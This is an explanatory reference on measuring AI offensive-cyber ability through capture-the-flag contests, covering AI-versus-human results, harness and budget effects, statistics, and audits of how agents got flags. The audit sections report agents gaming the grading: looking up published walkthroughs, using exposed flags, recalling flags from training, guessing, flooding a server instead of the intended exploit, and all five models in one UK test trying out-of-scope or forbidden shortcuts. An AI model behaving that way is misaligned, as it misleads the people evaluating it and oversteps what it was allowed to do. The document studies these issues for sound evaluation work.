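The report's headline is that AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' rate. Hack The Box calculated this by dividing the AI teams' solve rate on each challenge by the human teams' rate, then averaging the ratios. For example, a hard challenge solved by 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams would raise the average more than an easy one solved by 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams.

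Other figures in the report show a smaller advantage. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the 87 AI teams solved an average of 27% of the challenges and the 441 human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Counting the remaining active teams as zeros lowers the averages to about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7. Much of the 3.2-fold advantage therefore comes from the 517 human teams that attempted a challenge but never solved one, and some comes from the averaging method.

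The advantage shrank to 1.69-fold among the top 5% of teams on each side. Since 5% of 120 teams is only six, a few strong or weak entrants could change that figure substantially. These top AI teams were also about four times as fast, by median time to solve each challenge.

The top human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an account by the developer who came fifth on the AI side, reports three challenges that no AI team solved, two on binary exploitation and one on blockchain software. These results are hard to reconcile with the view of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose agent won the AI event, that jeopardy contests are now a "solved game" for a well-built agent.

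Alias Robotics and Hack The Box both have a commercial interest. Alias Robotics sells security AI. Hack The Box trains companies' security staff, and in December 2025, a month after NeuroGrid, it launched a service for testing AI agents, as Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles* (2026) reports. In the NeuroGrid report, Hack The Box tells security executives that AI makes teams much more productive and that they should invest in skilled people to direct it. Both messages could help it sell its services. The underlying counts may well be right, and they are better evidence than the headline ratio or the advice.

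### Results from other contests

In 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions designed mainly for people. Claude's results varied widely with the difficulty of the event. It solved 32 of 41 challenges at picoCTF, a contest for school students, and 19 of 20 at AI vs. Humans. It solved none at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests, although about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none.

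At an invitation-only contest for technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th of about 180 teams. An agent can work on many easy challenges at once and then get stuck, so CAI's 22nd place after three hours of Cyber Apocalypse does not reliably indicate where it would have finished.

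Two of the seven were defence contests, in which teams protected a network from human attackers. Claude came 10th of 28 in a qualifier, where the attackers targeted it less aggressively than the human teams, and sixth of nine in the regional round. It never managed to use one server, because of a problem that a benchmark designer would be unlikely to think of testing for. Logging in started an aquarium animation, and the text-art fish filled Claude's working memory. By the time Claude had summarised its progress and started afresh, it had forgotten that it was trying to log in.

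People and AI agents compete together in the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, Hack The Box's annual contest for corporate security teams. In 2026, 54 teams registered 93 accounts for AI agents, of which 46 were active. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that these accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had one, compared with 16 of the next 75.

Hack The Box acknowledges that the agents may not have caused the better results, since strong teams may adopt new tools sooner. The number of teams solving every challenge rose from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026, but the challenges and competitors also changed. The 4.2% figure may understate the role of AI, because a person can get a solution from a chatbot and submit the flag from an ordinary account.

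### What a rank leaves out

A team's percentile depends on which teams are counted. Many teams register for a free online contest and never solve anything. The table gives four results, first as a share of all registered teams and then as a share of teams that solved at least one challenge. The last result comes from Palisade's follow-up study, *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025).

| Contest and entrant | Rank | Among registered teams | Among teams that solved something |
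|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, CAI | 20th | Top 5.0% of 403 | Top 12.7% of 158 |
| Cyber Apocalypse, CAI | 859th | Top 10.6% of 8,129 | Top 21.5% of 3,994 |
| picoCTF, Claude | 297th | Top 2.8% of 10,460 | Top 4.5% of 6,533 |
| ASIS CTF qualifier, GPT-5 | 25th | Top 3.5% of 715 | Top 6.8% of 368 |

The share of registered teams that solve at least one challenge differs between contests. *CTFusion* (2026), a benchmark that uses live contests, lists 985 teams at UIUCTF, of which 65% solved a challenge, and 1,059 at CubeCTF, of which 35% did. A place in the top 5% of registered teams would therefore be a weaker result at CubeCTF than at UIUCTF.

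Removing teams that solved nothing still doesn't make the two sides comparable, because entrants select themselves. A person needed only an account to try a NeuroGrid challenge, but an AI team first had to connect an agent to the contest platform, which probably put off casual entrants. The AI event also offered $50,000 in credits to the top three. Human teams also varied in size. A solo player finished in the top four of NeuroGrid's human event, while many top teams at AI vs. Humans had five members.

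Teams labelled "AI" also received different amounts of human help. At AI vs. Humans, an Anthropic researcher started Claude 32 minutes late and went back to moving house while it worked. Reworr and colleagues pasted some challenges into ChatGPT by hand and showed it the error message when a solution failed. At NeuroGrid, 0ca restarted agents that had stopped, encouraged them to try new approaches, and solved five challenges in what 0ca calls a human-in-the-loop phase. NeuroGrid's results therefore compare people directing AI with people who had agreed not to use it.

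0ca tried different combinations of models and tools in turn, and a success with any of them counted. In this respect, a contest score is like pass@k with a large and unknown k, so it can't be compared with a benchmark score from one unaided attempt.

### How AI entrants weaken the human baseline

Difficulty ratings such as first-solve time assume that people solved the challenges themselves. If contestants use AI, the recorded times fall even though the challenges are no easier. Suppose a challenge takes skilled people four hours unaided and one hour with an agent. In a contest full of AI users, its recorded time would be about one hour, and a model that later solved it would be credited with a one-hour task instead of a four-hour one. Time horizons based on such contests would be too short, and models would appear to improve more slowly than they do.

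*Skill or Shortcut*, from Carnegie Mellon's CyLab, reports that users of the institute's training platform began solving challenges faster in 2023, and that the change accelerated through 2025 into 2026. CyLab considers AI help the most plausible main cause, though it infers this from the size and timing of the change.

Solving a challenge does not show that a skilled person took part. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which people struggled with hard CTF challenges despite having eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025. RAND found that people with no security expertise can now solve all of those challenges with agents.

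Organisers have tried to keep human results separate, with limited success. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes an online contest that allowed some AI use but not fully automated solutions. Its organisers banned about 100 teams afterwards, based on evidence such as unconvincing write-ups, interviews and made-up flags. Another contest, KalmarCTF, offered a separate scoreboard for teams that said they had not used AI, but gave no prizes for it. Supervisors can enforce a ban on AI when everyone is in one room, but most ranking takes place online. Macaulay and colleagues rely on observation and three interviews, so they can't estimate how many contestants use AI.

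Contests from before capable models existed provide human times without AI help, but their solutions have had years to enter training data. New contests avoid that problem, though their human times may include a great deal of AI help. Testers can record that help, as researchers did for *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026). They ran a 24-hour contest on a university campus, gave participants an AI assistant that logged every exchange, and had autonomous agents attempt the same new challenges separately. These logs show how much help each person got from the assistant, but a baseline for unaided people still requires a supervised group working without AI.

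## Experiments on tools, prompts and budgets

A contest result depends on the model, its builders' choices, their budget and the help they give it. Researchers can separate these by giving the same model the same challenges and changing only the setup. In such experiments, changing the tools on the agent's machine, the format of its commands or its budget can change the score by more than the gap between two leading models.

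### Tools and prompts on the full NYU set

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, published in April 2026, reports results for ten models from seven providers on all 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench. The researchers started from D-CIPHER, a harness in which one agent plans the attack and assigns tasks to others. They added a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing, with more than 100 tools preinstalled. They also added agents that find out, during an attempt, which tools are available.

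The researchers used a factorial design, testing settings in combination instead of changing one at a time. This can reveal whether one setting alters the effect of another.

Replacing an ordinary Ubuntu Linux machine with the Kali machine raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points, or 19 of the 200 challenges. This gain was larger than the gap between the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, which solved 59%, and the runner-up, Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 52%.

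Extra help in the prompt was less useful. Automatic prompting, in which a model writes the agent's opening instructions for each challenge, often lowered the solve rate when the agent already had a well-equipped machine. So did category tips, which are standard advice on types of challenge such as cryptography or web. Perhaps generic advice steers a capable agent towards a common method when the challenge needs an unusual one, but the solve rates alone can't confirm that.

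Pairing a stronger model as planner with a weaker one as executor brought no meaningful benefit either. Agents that used one model throughout consistently did better than those that combined models.

The researchers note that their scores partly reflect how well each model works with the harness and with its provider's interface. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) shows how much compatibility can matter, citing a harness that scored 19.1% on one benchmark when a minimal adapter connected it to the tasks and 73.4% with a full adapter. A ranking of ten models under one harness may therefore favour the models that suit that harness.

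### More elaborate agents

Researchers disagree about whether D-CIPHER's division of labour helps. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists NYU CTF Bench scores of 19.0% for D-CIPHER and 13.5% for EnIGMA, a harness that gives a model interactive tools such as a debugger. The survey treats the scores as directly comparable and attributes the gap to D-CIPHER's use of three kinds of agent.

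*CTFusion* reports the opposite result from a better-controlled comparison. Its researchers ran both harnesses with the same three models on 180 of the NYU challenges, with three attempts at each. EnIGMA did better with every model and solved about 16% on average, compared with about 13% for D-CIPHER. This undermines the survey's explanation, but it doesn't prove that EnIGMA is the better design, because the team may have connected one harness more successfully than the other.

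Tests on programming tasks show similar swings. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software benchmark with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. It also cites differences of up to nearly 48 points for a single model, while papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances. However, some of the variation between harnesses could be ordinary differences between runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* argues that testers should compare the effect of a new harness with that of rerunning the old one. In its tests, no harness led consistently, and the better choice depended on the model.

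In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) repeated their runs, so their results show both kinds of variation. They chose 30 web challenges that had no public solutions and first solved them all by hand. Their simplest design was a single agent. The second added an evaluator that could reject an action before the agent carried it out, and the third also added a planner. They ran each design three times on every challenge with GPT-5. As a baseline, they ran Claude Code once with Claude Opus 4.5.

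| System | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Average solved per run | Average cost per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GPT-5 | 19 | 12 | 15.0 | $0.90 |
| With evaluator, GPT-5 | 19 | 14 | 16.7 | $0.64 |
| With evaluator and planner, GPT-5 | 19 | 16 | 17.7 | $0.59 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 19 | Only one run | 19.0 | $1.26 |

All four systems solved 19 of the 30 challenges, and Bouchari and colleagues call their performance comparable. But Claude Code did it in one run, while the GPT-5 agents had three chances at each challenge. Even the best GPT-5 design averaged fewer than 18 solved challenges per run. Claude Code's per-run lead could come from its harness, from Opus 4.5 or from luck in its only run.

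With GPT-5, adding an evaluator and a planner to the single agent made success more consistent and cut the average cost by about a third, but raised the average time per challenge from 337 seconds to 926. A tester with a ten-minute limit might therefore prefer the single agent, even though it costs more. The choice of model mattered more than either addition, as the single agent solved only nine challenges with GPT-4.1.

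The lack of a browser also held the scores down. Three of the challenges involved cross-site scripting, an attack in which the attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser. The planner recognised all three, but neither the GPT-5 agents nor Claude Code had a browser in which to complete the attack. Bouchari and colleagues suggest that the shared ceiling of 19 solved challenges reflects fundamental limits in how language models reason about security, but such limits can't explain these three of the 11 failures.

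### Command formats and sampling settings

A harness has to recognise a command in the model's response before running it. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) tests how much the required format matters. Its 15 newly written challenges cover the main kinds of activity in an intrusion, from scouting a target to defacing a website. The researchers tested 14 models in 80 configurations, including some that required the model to write its commands in XML, JSON or Markdown, three common ways of structuring text for a program to read.

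GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 points higher with XML than with JSON. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model also showed marked differences between formats, while Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 2 were more consistent. The researchers ran each configuration at least ten times per challenge, so GPT-4o's gap is unlikely to be due to chance. They found no straightforward reason why some models were much more sensitive to format than others.

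This complicates ranking models, because using the same format for every model may handicap some of them. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* instead uses each model's best configuration on each challenge and treats a single success in any configuration as proof that the model can do it. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it has a weakness for ranking. The number of runs varied from 10 to 228 across combinations of model and challenge, so some models had many more chances to succeed.

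Testers also choose settings that control a model's output. Temperature sets how random the choice of each word is. Top-p limits that choice to the most likely words, whose combined probability reaches a set value, so a top-p of 1 excludes nothing. A third setting caps the length of each response. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, varied all three with D-CIPHER on CTFTiny, a set of 50 challenges they selected from NYU CTF Bench to make experiments cheaper.

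Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38 of the 50 challenges with a temperature of 1, a top-p of 1 and a cap of 4,096 tokens, each the best value in its own experiment. The researchers conclude that strong models benefit from more randomness and that a medium-length cap works best.

The best values in these three experiments are D-CIPHER's default settings, so all three findings rest on a single configuration, which scored 38. If that score was lucky, the same luck would have produced a peak in all three experiments. Claude solved 32 to 34 challenges with a top-p between 0.25 and 0.85, and scores that close together suggest that luck alone is not a good explanation for 38. However, the researchers report only one attempt per challenge, and several more runs at the default settings would be a much better test.

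Changing temperature or top-p barely affected GPT-4.1's score, which peaked at 21 solutions across the two experiments. But the score fell from 20 to 10 when the cap on response length rose from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. Shao and colleagues suggest that longer responses distract the model. Testing this explanation would require the actual response lengths, because a higher cap allows longer responses but doesn't guarantee them.

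### Reruns that overturned low scores

The effect of a harness first became clear in 2024, when researchers repeated tests on which models had scored badly. One set of tests came from Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), which had asked models to exploit memory-handling flaws in small programs. The best model scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer-overflow tests, in which too much input spills into neighbouring memory. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

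Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test was unrealistically hard because models had to read a program's source code and reply at once with the input that would exploit it, without writing out any reasoning or trying anything. They built a harness called Naptime that let a model reason in writing, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt could last up to 16 steps.

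On the buffer-overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 when Glazunov and Brand reproduced Meta's method, and 20 attempts raised this only to 0.20. In the Naptime harness, the model scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten, so the harness was clearly the main cause of the improvement.

Better tools did not help every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 with 20 attempts in Naptime and 0.19 without it, probably because a weaker model struggles to use several tools in sequence. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with 20 attempts, but up to 0.72 after the researchers added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model that it needed to find and exploit a vulnerability to get a full score. Neither the original prompt nor Naptime's had included this information. The added sentence gave information about the task and did not mention permission.

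For the second set of tests, on more advanced memory flaws, Glazunov and Brand report that Naptime raised the top score from 0.24 to 0.76. The results for GPT-4 Turbo show that several separate changes contributed to the increase.

| Setup for GPT-4 Turbo | One attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's method, repeated | 0.16 | Not reported |
| Meta's prompt with better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.42 |
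| Naptime with better crash detection | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Meta's prompt with better crash detection, easy shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Naptime with better crash detection, easy shortcut removed | 0.32 | 0.55 |

A model passes these tests by making the program crash. Better crash detection doubled the one-attempt score without any change to the model or its tools. The researchers then found that many of the programs could be crashed much more easily than the designers intended. Once they removed this shortcut, Naptime gave only a small advantage on a single attempt (0.32 against 0.26) and a much larger one with 20 attempts (0.55 against 0.32). The rerun still showed that Meta's method had underestimated the models, but much of the increase from 0.24 to 0.76 had little to do with the tools.

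Researchers also reassessed models on InterCode-CTF, the set of high-school challenges. GPT-4 solved 40 of its 100 tasks in the original study, and Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81. The EnIGMA agent later solved 72 of 100. In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reported a score of 81 of 85, or 95%, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They worked with Palisade Research, which later organised the AI vs. Humans track.

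Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, mostly because these needed internet resources that were no longer available. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, it solved 72 of the remaining 85, or 85%, so their real lead over it could be as small as 10 points instead of the apparent 23. They also allowed five attempts per task and used a newer model, o1-preview, to plan.

Their results for GPT-4o alone are a fairer measure of the harness's contribution. With the original InterCode design, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. With the new design, it solved 79 in five attempts, even when it did its own planning. In the new design, the model reasoned before each command, had 30 turns instead of 10, and had a longer record of earlier steps and more security tools.

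The researchers then undid individual changes to their best agent, which had solved 81 tasks:

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved out of 85 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini replaces GPT-4o for reasoning and commands | 71 |
| Original method of reading commands | 73 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No extra software packages | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |

The agent solved eight fewer tasks with the original way of reading commands, almost as large a drop as when it switched to a much smaller model. This fits the 3CB result on command formats. The other losses were small, but they probably understate the value of each change, because an agent that gets five attempts at easy tasks can often make up for one missing component.

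Published solutions may also have raised the scores. When the team told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of those tasks were very easy. The researchers suspect that the models had seen part of the benchmark in training. That could inflate all of GPT-4o's scores, but it can't easily explain why the same model's score rose from 43 to 79.

### How large a budget to allow

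The early reruns gave models up to 16 or 30 steps, but recent models can use far more. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing company Irregular report that models released since November 2025 can benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. In a later post, AISI adds that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million.

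Each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling would add roughly 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt. An average run at the 50-million limit cost AISI about $10, which is affordable for one attempt but adds up over many tasks and repeats.

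Longer runs also require managing the model's memory. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier part of a long record with a summary. Their data include ten models on 71 CTF tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The model could keep submitting flags and received feedback on whether each was correct. A test that accepts only one answer would be harder with the same token budget.

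Across seven benchmarks, including the CTF tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually made better use of large budgets. Testing with a small budget can therefore hide progress between generations. They recommend publishing a curve of scores by budget and comparing models at equal budgets.

Models can also be given equal budgets in dollars instead of tokens, as Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) did in *Beyond Success Rate*. They ran 39 Cybench tasks three times each in one harness and counted refusals as failures. When models could spend up to $2.10 per attempt, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1%, DeepSeek v4 Flash 86.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 76.2%. If DeepSeek had been stopped at $0.80, it would have scored 76.1%, almost the same as Opus 4.8 with the $2.10 limit.

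A spending limit favours cheaper models, because the same money buys more tokens. A limit on tool calls would have favoured GPT-5.5, which averaged about 21 per attempt, compared with 145 for DeepSeek. Both are legitimate comparisons, the first of what an attacker can afford and the second of how efficiently a model works.

The limit also matters when scores come from different testers. Opus 4.8 scored 76.2%, while Anthropic reported 100% for Opus 4.6 using a different set of tasks and a different setup, so the gap is not evidence that Opus 4.8 is worse.

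### Sampling error and repeated runs

Two runs with identical settings can still produce different scores. The choice of challenges adds uncertainty too, since the model might have scored higher or lower on another 40 challenges of the same kind.

If a model attempts n challenges once each and solves a share p, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a 50% solve rate on 40 challenges, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079, or about 8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, roughly ±15 points, so the model's solve rate on similar challenges could plausibly be from 35% to 65%. With 200 challenges, the interval is still about ±7 points.

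The difference between two models' scores is even more uncertain. If each model attempted its own random set of 40 challenges and solved about half, the standard error of the gap would be about 11 percentage points. The gap would have to exceed roughly 22 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Giving both models the same challenges helps show which is better, provided that the analysis compares their results task by task. Suppose that Model A solves 20 of 40 challenges and Model B solves 14. If A solves everything that B solves and six more, that is good evidence that A is better. Were the models equally good, each of those six would be as likely to go to B as to A, and the chance of all six going to the same model would be 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%. But the same totals could also arise if A solves 13 challenges that B misses and B solves seven that A misses. That is not good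 evidence that A is better, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 26% of the time.

Repeated runs make this kind of comparison more precise. In the experiment by Bouchari and colleagues, the single GPT-5 agent succeeded in 45 of its 90 runs, and the version with an evaluator and planner succeeded in 53. Most challenges gave the same result every time, but the single agent had mixed results on seven challenges and the other version on three.

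For a challenge with one or two successes in three runs, the estimated variance of one run is 1/3, so the three runs together have a variance of 1. There are ten such results, so the difference in total successes has a variance of 10 and a standard error of about 3.2. The difference of eight successes is about 2.5 standard errors. The elaborate version was therefore probably better on these 30 challenges, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

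Ignoring the pairing would hide this result. The gap of 9 points would have a standard error of about 12, as if the two designs had faced different sets of challenges. The paired result applies only to these 30 challenges, however. To find out whether the elaborate design is better at web challenges in general, the researchers would need more challenges, since further runs on the same 30 would add little.

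AISI estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, and accounts for error from both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. It recalculates each estimate 1,000 times, randomly redrawing the tasks and runs, and reports the range of results.

### Two published scores compared

Claude 4 Sonnet scored 76% in the CTFTiny experiment, and the later Claude 4.5 Opus scored 59% in the factorial study. Both scores come from NYU challenges and a version of D-CIPHER, so a reader might conclude that the older model is better at hacking. Several differences in the setup could affect the gap:

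- Sonnet attempted 50 selected challenges, while Opus attempted all 200. Shao and colleagues chose the 50 by checking how many of 12 earlier agent configurations had solved each one, and aimed to avoid challenges that were trivial or prohibitively hard.
- Opus worked with an extended version of D-CIPHER that included the Kali machine and agents for finding tools. These probably raised its score.
- Automatic prompting or category tips could have raised or lowered either score, depending on the tools available.
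- Sonnet ran at D-CIPHER's default temperature, top-p and response limit, which gave its best result of all the settings tested. Other settings for Opus would affect the comparison.
- Sonnet had one attempt at each challenge. More attempts, a larger budget or a different rule for submitting flags would favour Opus.
- Refusals and faults in the providers' interfaces may have affected the two models differently.
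- Sonnet's score has a standard error of about 6 points and Opus's about 3.5, before allowing for the way the 50 challenges were selected.

The choice of challenges is the most likely explanation. Earlier agents had solved less than a fifth of the full NYU set, so many of its challenges were hard for them. Sonnet solved 38 of the 50 challenges it attempted, but its score on all 200 could in principle be anywhere from 19% to 94%, depending on how it would have done on the other 150. The better tools would, if anything, have helped Opus.

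A list of the challenges that Opus solved would largely settle the question, because readers could calculate Opus's score on the same 50 and compare the models task by task without rerunning either.

### What a report needs to state

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that every benchmark report identify both the model and the configuration of its harness. AISI also asks testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. Kassianik and colleagues record whether the provider had verified their account, since verification can change what a model is allowed to do. Together with the experiments above, these suggest a minimum for any CTF score that others are meant to compare:

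1. The exact model version, its reasoning and sampling settings, the safeguards in place and the type of account.
2. The exact list of challenges, with a reason for every omission.
3. The harness version, the full prompt, the format for commands, the installed tools and any internet access.
4. The limits on tokens, turns, time and spending, and how the harness shortens a long record.
5. The number of independent attempts, the number of flags the model may submit in each, and whether it learns that a flag is wrong.
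6. The scoring rule, including the value of k if the score is pass@k, and separate counts of refusals and technical faults.
7. The result of every run on every challenge, with an estimate of the uncertainty in the overall score.

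## Audits of how the flag was obtained

An agent that gets a flag by breaking into the target earns the same point as one that copies the answer from a blog. Even with a full record of every run's result, a reader could tell the two apart only from the transcripts.

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, searched its old transcripts for shortcuts. Hamin and Edelman, who introduce the results, distinguish solution contamination, in which an agent finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which it passes the automatic check without doing the intended task. CAISI gives examples of several routes:

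| Route | What happened |
|---|---|
| Looking up the answer | GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of a Cybench challenge and submitted the flag it contained |
| Finding an exposed flag | Agents discovered a Cybench flag in a configuration file that CAISI had accidentally left within reach |
| Using an unintended attack | GPT-4o had to make a server hang by exploiting a specific flaw, but flooded it with random data instead |
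| Guessing | All 14 models tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded |

A model can also recall a flag from its training data.

Successful shortcuts were rare. Hamin and Edelman report that they occurred in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and at least 4.8% on CVE-Bench, the test with the flooded server. CAISI caught only o3 and GPT-5 solving Cybench challenges by looking up answers, and both were among the most capable models it examined.

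Attempts to cheat are more common. The UK's AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and all five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI counts any out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut as cheating, including attacks on unrelated systems, CyberScoop reports. These attempts do not necessarily inflate scores. AISI reads the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and knows of no successful cheating in them.

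### CTF-ABACUS

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, published in August 2026, introduces CTF-ABACUS, a method for classifying every recovered flag by its origin. The researchers ran six models on 240 challenges from InterCode-CTF, Cybench, CTFTiny and a set from Hack The Box. Three models came from US companies (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) and three from Chinese companies (Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2). All six used the D-CIPHER harness, with a limit of $3 per attempt.

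CTF-ABACUS first puts the transcript into a single sequence of actions and outputs. A judge model labels each step with a technique and a stage of a standard security test, such as information gathering or exploitation. The software then finds where the flag first appeared, whether in the target's output, an outside source or the agent's reasoning. The judge also looks for the first step that genuinely exploited the target. A run counts as a genuine solve if the target revealed the flag after that step, and as an "undemonstrated exploit" if the target revealed it without any such step. Human experts reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning.

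The researchers collected 1,435 attempts and excluded 47 that they could not evaluate. Agents recovered 1,056 flags in the rest. The paper's totals give the following breakdown, using the labels from the Claude judge:

| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack carried out on the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the agent's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Revealed by the target without a demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
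| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The 115 flags worked out in reasoning resemble the PAPERBOAT puzzle at the start of this reference, which a model could solve without running a command. Solving a puzzle this way can still show skill in cryptography. The researchers call the last four groups, 16.2% of the flags, unsupported. Most of these were exposed flags, and only 17 came from recall or lookup.

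In one case of recall, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to examine in an InterCode task, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. In a case of lookup, Opus 4.8 could not reach the website it was meant to attack, so it found the flag in the organisers' public solution.

Exposure is harder to interpret. Some beginner challenges require the solver only to run a supplied script that prints the flag, so there is no attack to demonstrate. The researchers acknowledge that the intended solution to a trivial challenge can look like a shortcut. Part of the 16.2% reflects challenges that were very easy or badly built, so the figure is not a rate of cheating.

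In CTF-ABACUS, the share of recovered flags that were unsupported ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. The Cybench figure is not directly comparable with CAISI's 0.3%, because CAISI divided by all runs and counted only successes through internet lookup, while CTF-ABACUS divides by recovered flags and includes exposed ones.

Faults in the setup may also have made the 31.0% figure for Cybench higher than it would be on a working copy. The median model recovered only 36% of the flags, while Kassianik and colleagues, with a lower spending limit, had measured more than twice that rate for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on nearly the same tasks. If other targets were unreachable, as in the lookup case, agents would have lost many genuine solves but could still have found flags by shortcuts.

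### Effect on rankings

Counting only flags backed by an executed attack lowered every model's score by between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points. Across all models, the share of runs counted as solved fell from 76% to 55%. The paper gives the drops for each model as percentages, but its totals fit only if they are percentage points.

The models' ranking also changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on the Hack The Box challenges.

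These changes are weak evidence that one model cheats more than another. The largest and smallest corrections differ by 5.2 points, so two models could swap places overall only if their original scores were within 5.2 points of each other. With one attempt at each of 240 challenges, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the original order of models that close was already uncertain. The researchers found that which model was used explained no more of the variation between runs than chance would, while the choice of benchmark explained far more. The average correction was 11.4 points on CTFTiny and 29.8 on InterCode.

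Of the 196 challenges on which at least one model recovered the flag, 40.3% had some recoveries with an executed attack and some without. Only five challenges exposed their flags to all six models. A benchmark's designers could fix or remove those five, but that would not solve the problem, because a tester would still have to examine each run of the others.

A simple search for suspicious commands does not help either. The researchers ran a keyword detector on the command that first produced each flag, and it marked 28.2% of the flags from executed attacks and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. A command that prints the readable text inside a program may be a sensible step in an analysis, or it may simply reveal a flag that the challenge's author forgot to hide.

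### Reliability of model judges

CTF-ABACUS used Opus 4.8 as both a contestant and a judge. To guard against favouritism, the researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge every run, and they hid the agents' reasoning from both judges during step labelling. Models also scored how well the labels fitted the transcripts, giving an average of 98.3 out of 100. This score offers limited reassurance because each checker came from the same family as the judge whose labels it checked and could share its mistakes.

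Security researchers also examined 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine-solve verdicts and 86.7% of the undemonstrated-exploit verdicts. If the researchers were always right, the sample was representative and every error confused these two labels, about 50 of the 770 genuine solves would move into the unsupported group and about 20 of the 151 exposed flags would move out. The unsupported share would rise from 16% to 19%. Errors of this size would not change the main result, but they could erase small differences between models.

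Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested judges for a different job in DeepRed, their benchmark of simulated break-ins. The judge decides whether an agent reached each checkpoint on the way to the flag. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of checkpoints on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each rater passes 30% of the checkpoints, they would agree by chance on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of them. If they agree on 90%, kappa is 0.32 / 0.42, or about 0.76.

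Four people rated 60 transcripts, with two raters for each, and their average kappa was 0.78. The automatic version uses one model to summarise the long transcript and another to judge the summary. The best of 12 combinations, Gemini 3 Flash as summariser and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, reached a kappa of 0.72 against the human ratings. That is close to the agreement between humans, but choosing the best combination on the same transcripts probably inflates it.

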